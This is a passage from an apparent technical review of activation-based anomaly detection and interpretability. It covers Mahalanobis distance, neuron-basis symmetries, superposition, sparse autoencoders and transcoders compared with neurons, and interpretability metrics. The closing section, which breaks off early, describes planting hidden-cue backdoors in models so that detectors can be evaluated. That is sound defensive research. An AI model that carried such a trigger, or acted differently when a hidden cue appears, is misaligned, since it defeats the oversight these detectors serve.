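| Mahalanobis distance | 9.5 / 1.5 | 9.5 / 1.5 | 9.5 / 1.5 |
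| Diagonal version | 2.1 / 2.1 | 9.6 / 1.5 | 9.5 / 1.5 |
| Euclidean distance from the mean | 2.1 / 2.1 | 3.4 / 1.5 | 2.1 / 2.1 |

With the full Mahalanobis distance, the basis affects only the explanation of an alarm. The rug's squared distance is 90 in either basis, and multiplying each entry of x − μ by the matching entry of Σ⁻¹(x − μ) gives each coordinate's contribution. In the neuron basis, each neuron contributes 45. In the second basis, "fur" contributes 0 and "fur minus face" contributes all 90, which makes the explanation much easier to read.

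Adding directions doesn't help by itself either. Projecting an activation of 1,000 neurons onto 30,000 directions gives 30,000 numbers, all of them weighted sums of the same 1,000. Their covariance matrix has no ordinary inverse, but a pseudo-inverse, which ignores combinations that never vary, gives the same Mahalanobis distance as the original neurons. An SAE can give a different distance only because its ReLU or top-k step sets most of the values to zero.

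Detectors used in practice differ slightly from the one in the theorem. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) first scales each activation to length 1, because the distance otherwise depends heavily on length and the detector misses anomalies with short activations. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) does the same and then multiplies by Σ^(−1/2), which turns Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) adds 0.00001 times the identity matrix to the covariance matrix. Rotations preserve lengths and leave the identity matrix unchanged, so all these detectors still give the same scores after any rotation. Other changes of basis can change the scores.

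A rotation can therefore change which inputs a detector flags only if the score treats the coordinates separately (as the diagonal distance does), drops some of them (as the distance along the top few components does) or forces most of them to zero (as the SAE scores do). A basis whose directions are not perpendicular or differ in length can also change Euclidean scores, including the local outlier factor, because it stretches some differences more than others. In all other cases, the basis affects only how a person interprets the alarm.

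### Why the neuron axes are special

Rotations make little difference to detection, but they matter to the network itself, because its nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, work out which transformations the nonlinearity allows. They ask which invertible matrices A one can apply before a nonlinearity σ and still compensate for afterwards, in the sense that some invertible matrix B satisfies

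σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x.

If σ leaves its input unchanged, every A qualifies. For ReLU, A qualifies only if it permutes the neurons and multiplies each one by a positive number. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in older networks, A qualifies only if it is a permutation.

One example rules out a 45-degree rotation for ReLU. ReLU turns the activation (0, −1) into (0, 0), and multiplying that by any B still gives (0, 0). But rotating (0, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (0.71, −0.71), which ReLU turns into (0.71, 0), so no choice of B makes the two results equal.

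Godfrey and colleagues also prove a converse. If every permitted transformation maps a finite set of rays from the origin onto itself, then each ray in the set lies along a neuron axis, in the positive or negative direction. One can therefore identify the special axes from the nonlinearity alone, without any data.

They checked the argument on a small image classifier with about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They transformed the weights of one layer, froze the network up to that point and trained the rest for another 50 epochs. The network recovered far more of its accuracy after a random permutation and rescaling than after a random rotation. However, the theory leaves out weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights that breaks the rescaling symmetry, and it needs changes for networks with residual connections.

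The rescaling symmetry is a problem for detectors that use Euclidean distances or cosines between activations. Doubling all the weights and the bias that feed a ReLU neuron, and halving the weights that lead out of it, leaves the network's outputs unchanged but doubles the neuron's values, which changes these distances and cosines. Both versions of Mahalanobis distance stay the same, because they divide by the spread.

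The symmetry argument shows that the neuron axes differ from all other axes, but it does not prove that concepts lie along them. Rotation experiments are needed to test whether people find concepts more easily along the neuron axes. There may also be more concepts than neurons, in which case many concepts cannot have their own axis.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

Suppose a layer of two neurons has to represent three concepts. It can give them the unit vectors

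w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87),

which point 120 degrees apart. The cosine between any two is −0.5. If the concepts have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the activation is a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃, and projecting it onto w₁ gives

a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃.

The last two terms are interference from the other concepts. A ReLU after the projection removes negative results:

| Strengths | Projections | After ReLU |
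|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A single concept is recovered perfectly, but two equally strong concepts are each recovered at half strength, and a weak concept is not recovered when a strong one is also present. When all three concepts are present, the activation is the same as for an empty input, so no detector that reads this layer can distinguish these two cases in any basis.

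Interference is tolerable when concepts are sparse. If each of the three concepts is present in half of all inputs, independently of the others, 57% of the inputs with any concept have more than one and therefore have interference. If each is present in 1% of inputs, only 1% do. An alternative to the triangle is to store two concepts exactly and always guess the average for the third. If each concept has strength 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the expected squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³ for the triangle and p − p² for the alternative, so the triangle is better whenever p is below one third.

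Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that small networks learn such arrangements in training. Their model compresses a list of concept strengths x into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and tries to recover it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), with some concepts counting more towards the error than others. With five concepts and two dimensions, the result depended on how often each concept was absent:

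- When all concepts were always present, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest.
- When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions.
- At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

Larger versions also produced triangles and tetrahedra. Without the ReLU, the model never stored more concepts than it had dimensions and behaved much like PCA. The ReLU makes a difference because it removes negative interference without adding error as long as only one concept is present, as the table's first row shows. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, which are far larger and whose true concepts nobody knows.

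### When sparsity determines the directions

PCA cannot find the three directions in the triangle. If the concepts are equally common and equally strong, the covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity, so the variance is the same in every direction in the plane. Mahalanobis distance is then a rescaled Euclidean distance. But if only one concept occurs at a time, the activations lie along three distinct rays, and a sparse coding method can find them.

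*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives conditions under which dictionary learning must recover the true directions. It assumes that each data point is exactly Da, where the m columns of the dictionary D are directions and the code a has at most k non-zero entries. Different codes of this kind must give different data points, which is equivalent to any 2k columns of D being linearly independent. The data must also contain enough examples of every combination of k directions. Then any other dictionary with m directions that reproduces the data exactly, using at most k directions for each data point, has the same directions up to order and scale.

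For k = 1 the proof is short. Every data point lies on one of m different lines through the origin, and the competing dictionary must represent each point with a single direction. It therefore needs a direction along each line, and since it has only m directions, it has exactly one per line.

The triangle meets the condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2. Any two of its directions are independent, but w₁ + w₂ = −w₃, so the same activation has one code with two active concepts and another with only one. (The theorem allows negative codes. With non-negative strengths only, as in an SAE, this particular ambiguity disappears.)

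The data requirement is harder to meet. Drawing k + 1 random examples for every combination of k directions is enough, but with 1,000 directions and k = 3, this means about 665 million examples. With 32,768 directions and k = 32, the number of combinations exceeds 10¹⁰⁰. Smaller samples may also work, but the theorem does not guarantee it. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the result to noisy data, where sufficiently varied codes determine the directions approximately. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a 2025 theorem that applies the same condition to top-k SAEs with zero reconstruction error. Real SAEs always have some error, and retraining one often gives partly different directions.

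Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ask what happens when the learned dictionary is too small, as it nearly always is. They assume that activations really are sparse sums of "atomic" directions. Let pᵢ be the share of training inputs in which concept i is present, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all concepts except the m most common. They prove that a well-trained dictionary with m directions contains a close match for every concept with

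pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. If the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of concepts with this guarantee grows in proportion to √m, so one needs a dictionary four times as large to double it. In simulations they recovered many more concepts than the bound promises.

The theorem is discouraging for anomaly detection because it favours common concepts, and anomalies are rare. It also requires each concept to occur without each of the others reasonably often. If the reference photographs never show fur without a face, an SAE may learn a single direction (1, 1)/√2 for both. The fur rug has zero projection onto that direction, so it would not activate the latent.

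### Whether a direction is the right unit

All of these results assume that a concept is a direction. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, object that in a nonlinear network the meaning of a direction can depend on how far along it an activation lies. Suppose a value x feeds two neurons in the next layer that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x − 3). For x = 1 the next layer's activation is (1, 0), and for x = 3 it is (3, 3), which points in a different direction. Similarly, when they scaled up the activation for a photograph of a cougar in the image classifier InceptionV1, the network classified the photograph as a cheetah.

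They propose polytopes as the alternative. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, and a polytope is a flat-sided region of activations that all switch on the same later neurons. Within one polytope, the rest of the network is a single linear function plus a constant, so directions keep their meaning. Neighbouring polytopes differ in whether one neuron is on, and the network usually behaves similarly in both.

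The evidence is mixed. In InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2, most clusters of nearby activations had a single meaning. Polytope boundaries were also slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, and the difference grew in later layers. But Black and colleagues had expected the predicted class to change where boundaries are dense, and when they scaled activations up, it often changed where boundaries were sparse. Directions they found with non-negative matrix factorisation also mostly had a single meaning, which is hard to reconcile with a strong form of the objection. They are unsure whether polytopes, whose number grows exponentially with the number of neurons, are worth using.

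*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle position. It treats a concept as a set of inputs. Each latent of a ReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, so a single latent can pick out a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. A concept surrounded by others needs several latents, and an input belongs to it if all of them are active. In one artificial example of this kind, the best single latent reached an F1 score of 0.41, and seven latents together reached 0.89. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of selected inputs that are correct, and recall, the share of correct inputs that are selected.) Directions are still the building blocks, but an explanation that names one latent at a time would miss the concept.

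The objection matters for detection in practice because a score that uses only the angle of an activation, such as cosine similarity, cannot flag an input whose activation has an ordinary direction but an extreme length. Scaling activations to length 1 has the same limitation, although Müller and Hein found that it improves detection on their image benchmarks.

### Concepts missing from the dictionary

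When an SAE has no latent for a concept, what happens to it depends on where the concept's direction lies relative to the directions the SAE learned.

Take a layer of three neurons and an SAE with two latents, "fur" along (1, 0, 0) and "face" along (0, 1, 0). An ordinary photograph has the activation (3, 2, 0) and the code (3, 2). Now add a new concept with strength 2:

| Direction of the new concept | Activation | Code | Reconstruction error |
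|---|---|---|---:|
| (0, 0, 1) | (3, 2, 2) | (3, 2) | 2 |
| (0.6, −0.8, 0) | (4.2, 0.4, 0) | (4.2, 0.4) | 0 |
| (0.83, 0.55, 0) | (4.7, 3.1, 0) | (4.7, 3.1) | 0 |

If the concept's direction is (0, 0, 1), the code is the same as for an ordinary photograph, and the whole concept appears in the reconstruction error. With (0.6, −0.8, 0), the error is zero, but the code is an unusual mixture of a lot of fur and hardly any face. With (0.83, 0.55, 0), fur and face increase in their usual proportion, so the activations resemble those of a close-up of an ordinary animal. If the reference data contain such close-ups, no score computed from this layer will flag the picture, whatever the basis.

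A detector that uses both the error and the code can catch the first two cases. Mahalanobis distance on the raw neurons can also catch them, without a dictionary, if normal photographs vary little along the direction in question.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested real SAEs on a concept missing from their training data. They used the image model DINOv3's activations on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. They trained the SAEs on nine of the classes, leaving out the tench, a freshwater fish. They then searched for the combination of latents that best picks out the tench photographs.

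With tench in the training data, a single latent of a top-k SAE detected tench with an F1 of 0.98. Without tench, the best combination of latents reached 0.80. For ReLU SAEs, F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.74, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61 after the drop, so the latents gave few false positives but missed 39% of the tench. The errors on the other nine classes hardly changed. The SAEs trained without tench still represented it, but incompletely, through a mixture of latents learned for other things.

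The missing 39% is due to the SAE, because a linear classifier trained directly on the DINOv3 activations separated tench from the other classes with an error of about 0.001% on its training data. Tench is the easiest of the ten classes to separate this way, so a less distinctive concept might well have a higher error.

The result is also weaker evidence for anomaly detection than it appears from the F1 scores, because Zhang, Lin and colleagues used labelled tench photographs to choose the latents. Someone looking for an unexpected concept has no such labels and would have to notice that an unusual set of familiar latents was active together.

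## Whether learned directions are easier to understand than neurons

Spotting an unusual set of latents helps a person only if the latents are labeled correctly. Neurons need labels too, and researchers have disagreed since 2013 about whether neurons or other directions are easier to label. Their answers depend on which layer they study, whether they look at strong or weak activations, and how they measure ease of understanding.

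### Rotating the neurons of an image classifier

The simplest way to judge whether a direction is understandable is to collect the inputs with the largest projections onto it and see whether they have something in common. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues did this for single neurons and random directions in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In a classifier of handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the top photographs for neurons and for random directions looked equally coherent. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that neurons are no better than a random basis for inspecting a layer.

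They judged by eye, without a score, and looked only at the images with the largest projections onto each direction. This test is lenient because those images tend to have similar activations, so they will usually look alike if the layer places similar pictures near one another. People can also nearly always think of a theme for a row of similar pictures.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human eye with a score. They combined several collections of photographs whose labels cover 1,197 concepts, including objects, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. They then scored each neuron as follows:

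1. Find the value that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in the photographs.
2. Mark every location where the neuron exceeds that value. Call this set M.
3. For each concept, take the set L of locations that carry its label, and compute the overlap |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L| over the whole collection.
4. Give the neuron the label of the concept with the largest overlap, and count it as a detector of that concept if the overlap is above 0.04.

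A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector.

The threshold of 0.04 is low enough that a polysemantic neuron can pass. Suppose the photographs have 10,000 locations, so that the neuron marks 50 of them, and lamps cover 100. If six of the marked locations show lamps, the overlap is 6/(50 + 100 − 6), or 0.042, and the neuron counts as a lamp detector, even though 44 of its 50 strongest responses are to something else and it misses 94 of the 100 lamp locations.

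The score also misses very rare concepts. If a concept covers one location in 10,000 and the neuron marks that location, the overlap is at most 1/50, or 0.02. So a neuron that responds more strongly to a rare watermark than to anything else would not count as a watermark detector. No neuron can count as a detector for a concept that has no label in the collection.

Bau and colleagues checked the labels with human raters, who saw 15 image patches per neuron and said whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of descriptions that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only neurons for which people had already found a valid description (194 of 256 in the last layer). *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations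 via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the work, reports that the raters did not know which labels came from people.

For the rotation test, Bau and colleagues drew a random rotation Q of the same layer's 256 coordinates and scored the rotated coordinates as if they were neurons. If f(x) is the layer's activation and g is the rest of the network, applying Qᵀ before g undoes the rotation and leaves the network's outputs unchanged, because g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)). But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew as the axes turned further.

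This is strong evidence against the conclusion of Szegedy and colleagues, at least for this layer and for concepts that people commonly name. It also shows that detection and understanding are separate questions. A full Mahalanobis distance would flag the same photographs before and after the rotation, but a person explaining an alarm by reading single coordinates would have far fewer usable labels afterwards.

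If the nonlinearity makes the neuron axes special, as the symmetry argument suggests, neurons should lose their advantage in a layer without one. Godfrey and colleagues checked this by repeating the rotation test on three ImageNet classifiers. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the neurons again matched more concepts than the rotated coordinates did. Rotation caused no such drop in a ResNet-50 they trained without the ReLU at the end of each residual block. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at that point, rotation increased the number of interpretable units.

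The result fits the prediction, but the two networks without the activation function had far fewer interpretable units in any basis. Removing the nonlinearity seems to have made neurons as hard to label as other directions, without making those directions easier to label.

Both rotation experiments compare neurons with *random* directions, whereas PCA, clustering and SAEs search for useful ones. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) searched image classifiers for such directions and found some that scored higher than individual neurons on an automated measure of interpretability. This is compatible with the rotation experiments, because most directions in a layer can be less interpretable than the neurons even if a few are more interpretable.

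### Random latents against random neurons

The best-known comparison in a large language model is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. They compared the SAE latents with the MLP neurons in earlier layers, because the axes of the residual stream have no special role.

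They first checked whether the latents were copies of neurons. In a sample from an SAE with about a million latents, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, then wrote explanations of 100 random latents and 100 random neurons from examples, and used each explanation to predict how active the unit would be on new text. On average, the predictions were significantly better for the latents. When people inspected 50 of each by hand, the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts and seemed much less interpretable.

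Claude 3 Opus also rated how well a description fits the text that activates a unit, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Latents again scored higher than neurons. This rating measures specificity, which is similar to precision. It does not measure sensitivity, or recall, which is whether the unit is active when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure, partly because unbiased examples of a concept are difficult to collect. They did check that a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge responds strongly to the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

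High specificity makes an alarm easy to explain, but sensitivity also matters for anomaly detection, because an inactive latent is evidence that a concept is absent only if the latent reliably activates when the concept is present. The SAEs also leave up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and no latent's description covers that part.

Other experiments raise doubts about what the automated scores measure. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compared SAEs trained on ordinary language models with SAEs trained on models with random weights. Latents from the two groups could get surprisingly similar scores, although a random model has learned nothing. One possible reason is that even a random network gives each word its own activation, so a latent may be very easy to describe because it responds to only one word.

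Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and restricted the SAE. One version fixed the decoder directions at random values, another fixed the encoder directions, and a third kept each decoder direction's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more. They report an interpretability score of 0.87 for these restricted SAEs, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

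The third version is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to the direction of a real concept (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Two random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the restricted SAE can learn a lot about the concept without leaving its allowed region. The version with a fixed decoder can still learn which inputs activate each latent, and the score depends on those inputs. Random directions may therefore be worse than learned ones despite the near-tie, but the near-tie still makes a score of 0.90 poor evidence that an SAE has found the directions the network uses.

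*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used photographs of birds and everyday objects with concept labels to compare trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. Only scores that match latents to the labelled concepts, and a score called TAPAScore, clearly separated the trained SAEs from both controls. Another measure was even higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. But someone searching for an unexpected concept doesn't have labels for it.

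The comparison in Claude 3 Sonnet still holds, because the latents and neurons came from the same trained model and were tested the same way. The latents were easier to describe, but this doesn't show whether the descriptions correspond to steps in the model's computation.

### How few neurons a behaviour needs

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how many units one needs to reproduce a behaviour. Such a set of units is called a circuit. In their main test, a language model has to make a verb agree with its subject, so that "The parents" continues with "are" and not "is". Let m be the model's score for the correct form minus its score for the wrong one. They replaced all units outside the circuit with their average values and computed

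faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none),

where m_full is the value for the intact model and m_none the value when all the units are replaced. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but replaces the circuit and keeps the rest. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If m is 4 for the intact model, 0 with everything replaced, 3.6 with only the circuit intact and 0.2 with only the circuit replaced, the faithfulness is 0.9 and the completeness 0.05.

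In the open model Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures, and circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller. Neurons had done much worse in earlier work for two reasons. First, researchers had often used the MLP's output as the "neuron" baseline instead of its hidden units. The output mixes the hidden units together and has no special axes, and circuits built from it needed about 100 times as many units. Second, the results depended on the method for choosing the units. Neurons still did slightly worse than latents with integrated gradients, a common way of estimating how much each unit contributes, but they did as well as latents with a newer method, RelP.

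A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so Arora and colleagues also examined the two-step question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with a large effect on the answer and picked out 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". For five of the six groups, multiplying the activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of a different state. For most of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

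These interventions are better evidence of what a neuron does than a description of its top examples. The descriptions are less precise, since one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds primarily to Houston and one in the "say Austin" group responds primarily to words ending in "un". The 23 neurons were picked by hand and make up a tenth of the circuit, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

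The results from the two models are therefore compatible. A randomly chosen neuron can be hard to describe even if a few hundred neurons account for a particular behaviour. The main limitation of circuits for anomaly detection is that one has to start from an output that needs explaining. Circuits can help explain an alarm once another method has raised it.

### Latents that match a single neuron

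*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reported that neurons do well on standard tests if one ignores their weaker activations. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) attribute this to many learned latents being close copies of neurons. They studied transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input through sparse latents.

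Each neuron in a modern MLP multiplies two numbers, both computed from projections of the input. The inputs that make a neuron strongly positive differ from those that make it strongly negative, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two units. Each unit has an input direction, to which it responds, and an output direction, which it adds to the MLP's output. A latent matches a unit if its encoder direction is close to the unit's input direction and its decoder direction is close to the unit's output direction. "Close" means a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. Similarities this high are very unlikely to occur by chance in spaces of thousands of dimensions.

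They examined 13 publicly available transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In most of them, a fairly small share of the latents match a neuron, but these latents are active more than ten times as often as the others on average. For example, in one transcoder two-thirds of the way through Google's Gemma 3 4B, 9% of the latents match a neuron at the 0.6 threshold, and they account for 64% of all latent activations. Across the transcoders, matching latents account for 38% to 83% of activations, and in most they account for over half. At the stricter threshold of 0.7, averaged over the second half of each model's layers, they account for 14% to 59%, and for over half in seven of the 13 transcoders. The share is usually lower in early layers.

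This is compatible with the finding that most SAE latents in Claude 3 Sonnet have no strongly correlated neuron. That SAE reads the residual stream, which sums the contributions of many layers, while a transcoder imitates one MLP and can do so by copying its neurons. Templeton and colleagues also counted latents, and most of the transcoders' latents don't match a neuron either; the high figures for transcoders come from counting activations.

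The distinction is important for anomalies. Ordinary inputs mostly activate latents that match neurons, so a transcoder adds little to the description of them. A rare concept is more likely to have its own latent among those that match no neuron, because these are active much less often. The status of these latents is also the most doubtful.

One reason for doubt is that retraining a transcoder can produce mostly different latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of top-k transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting values. They counted a latent as reappearing if its encoder and decoder directions both had a close counterpart in the other run (a cosine above 0.7). With about 32,000 latents, 9,800 reappeared, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. With a million latents, only 22,000 reappeared, and 10,500 of those matched a neuron. Making the transcoder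 about 30 times as wide therefore little more than doubled the number of reproducible latents. But the number that reappeared without matching a neuron rose from about 2,200 to 11,500, so widening the transcoder did add some stable directions beyond the neurons.

The criterion may also miss some latents that represent the same concept in both runs. In these transcoders, the latents that match no neuron often stay close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine of 0.48. Suppose a latent keeps a cosine of 0.6 with its starting direction in each run, and the rest of its direction, a component of length 0.8, is the same in both runs. Since the two starting directions are unrelated, the cosine between the two final directions is about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is below the threshold.

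The pattern also depends on the type of transcoder. In a JumpReLU transcoder, each latent has its own learned threshold below which it stays at zero. In one with 262,000 latents, about 67,000 reappeared in a second run, but only 13,000 matched a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for the many latents that reappeared without matching a neuron. Their conclusion that the reproducible latents are mostly neurons therefore holds for top-k transcoders but not for all designs. Other research on retraining has focused on SAEs, where many latents also fail to reappear.

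Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether the latents reflect how the MLP works by comparing the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder at one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The Jacobian is a table of how much each coordinate of the output would change, for a given input, after a small change in each coordinate of that input. The cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3, both for the whole transcoder and for only the latents that match neurons, but it was only about 0.05 for all the other latents together.

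Whether the MLP's computation uses a latent may not matter much if the aim is only to flag strange inputs, because the latent can respond reliably to an unusual phrase either way. It matters more when someone wants to know whether the network has learned something it should not have, because a clearly labelled latent that the network does not use would be misleading evidence.

### Strong and weak activations

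Shabalin and Piotrowski used a sorting test to compare how clear neurons and latents are. They gave the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then had it match one more passage to one of the two units. In one version, the ten passages for each unit were those with the highest activations. In the other, the researchers sorted all the passages that activate the unit by activation strength, divided them into ten equal groups, and took one passage from each.

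In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neurons scored about as well as latents when the judge received only the strongest examples, but noticeably worse than latents when the examples came from the whole range of strengths.

The test can show that two units respond to different things, but a unit can pass even if it has more than one meaning. If one neuron responds to apples and sports fields and another to clocks and birds, the examples for each neuron show both of its meanings, so a new passage about apples is easy to assign. The test also doesn't measure sensitivity, since every passage shown activates one of the two units. The study used no human raters, so it is unknown how well people would do with the same examples.

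People usually label a neuron by the examples that activate it most strongly, but an anomaly can give it any value. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance may raise an alarm because two neurons have moderate values that rarely occur together, such as values that indicate fur without a face. The labels are then least reliable for the values that caused the alarm. Latents have this problem to a lesser degree. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent responds weakly to other landmarks and similar bridges.

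Part of the latents' advantage may come from ignoring weak activations. In the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical latent that matches a neuron is active about a third as often as the neuron, even if the neuron counts as active only when it is among the 32 strongest for that token. Setting a higher threshold for the neuron could give some of the same benefit, but it would miss any anomaly below that threshold.

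In other cases, latents separate meanings by combining neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Gemma 3 4B the Russian word for "red" to translate and found three relevant neurons in layer 22:

- Neuron 5039 responds to "red" but also to "transparent", and its strong activations include words such as "display" and "visibility".
- Neuron 7405 responds to colour words in general.
- Neuron 10102 responds to words that sound like "red", such as "ted" and "teddy".

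One transcoder had a latent whose strongest examples all contained the word "red". Its decoder direction was about 0.68 times that of neuron 5039 plus 0.38 times that of neuron 7405, with small contributions from two others. Neuron 5039 also activates on "transparent", which is not a colour, so adding neuron 7405 helps to separate the two meanings. A different transcoder for the same model had no such latent. Its closest equivalent was nearly a copy of neuron 5039 and mixed "red" with "transparent" as that neuron does. Whether a learned direction is clearer than a neuron can therefore depend on the transcoder, even for the same word in the same layer.

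### Rare phrases

For common concepts, single neurons can be better detectors than single latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the 113 text-classification tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had used for SAEs. For each task and layer, they picked the unit whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then kept the layer that did best. Across nine combinations of model and transcoder, the average AUROC was 0.84 to 0.88 for neurons and 0.79 to 0.85 for latents, and neurons scored higher in all nine.

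The exceptions were mostly tasks involving a particular pair of words, so the researchers built a larger test from 1,500 two-word phrases such as "social security" and "prime factors". The negative examples contain one of the two words without the other, so a unit that responds to "social" alone would not do well. They chose the best units for each phrase from the first six layers. They then looked up the passage in a large collection of web text that most strongly activates the best single unit, and checked whether it contains the phrase.

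| Units | AUROC in the first layer, one unit | AUROC in the first layer, eight units | Top passage contains the phrase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder | 0.99 | 1.00 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder | 0.99 | 1.00 | 21.7% |

In this experiment, learned directions improve detection only slightly but make it much easier to understand what was detected. Eight neurons together detect the phrases almost perfectly, so a detector that combines them would gain little from a transcoder. But someone who looked up the chosen neuron's strongest example to find out what it had detected would almost never see the phrase. With the Gemma transcoder, they would see it in about three cases out of four.

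The check is strict because it considers only the top passage. A neuron that responds moderately to "social security" and at full strength to something else would fail. That failure is realistic for someone who labels neurons by their top examples, but it doesn't prove that the neuron responds weakly or unreliably to the phrase.

The size of the advantage also varies greatly with training. The Qwen transcoder in the table was trained to reconstruct the MLP's output with subsets of its latents of many different sizes. An ordinary top-k transcoder for the same model had a similar AUROC, but its top passages contained the phrase in only 2.6% of cases. Neurons can also do better. Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLPs in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token. The top passage for neurons in these small MLPs contained the phrase in 20.1% of cases, about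 as often as for the better Qwen transcoder.

Each of these phrases also occurs at least 3,000 times in a sample of a billion tokens, and Shabalin and Piotrowski chose those whose two words are most strongly associated. The concepts an anomaly search looks for may be much rarer, or absent from the transcoder's training data.

Korznikov and colleagues studied the effect of rarity in a simulation where they knew the true directions. They created artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, which occurred at rates from about three in a million to 6%, and trained four types of SAE with as many latents as directions. The top-k SAE recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. All four still explained about 71% of the variance, so an SAE could reconstruct the activations well without having learned the rare directions.

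The phrase experiment suggests that this simulation understates how well some real transcoders perform. JumpReLU transcoders recovered under a tenth of the directions in the simulation, yet the one for Gemma 3 4B had a suitable latent for most phrases, including some that occur only a few times per million tokens. However, Korznikov and colleagues required a latent to point in nearly the right direction, while a latent passes the phrase test if its strongest example contains the phrase, whatever else the latent responds to.

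## Experiments in which the anomaly was planted

Measuring how well a detector catches anomalies requires knowing which inputs are anomalous. Nobody has a complete list of the inputs that trigger faults a network picked up by accident, so researchers often plant a fault themselves. They train a model to behave normally unless the input contains a hidden cue. They then fit a detector to the model's activations on trusted inputs without the cue, and use it to score new inputs with and without the cue. Because they know which inputs contain the cue, they can compute the detector's AUROC exactly.

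### Poisoned training data

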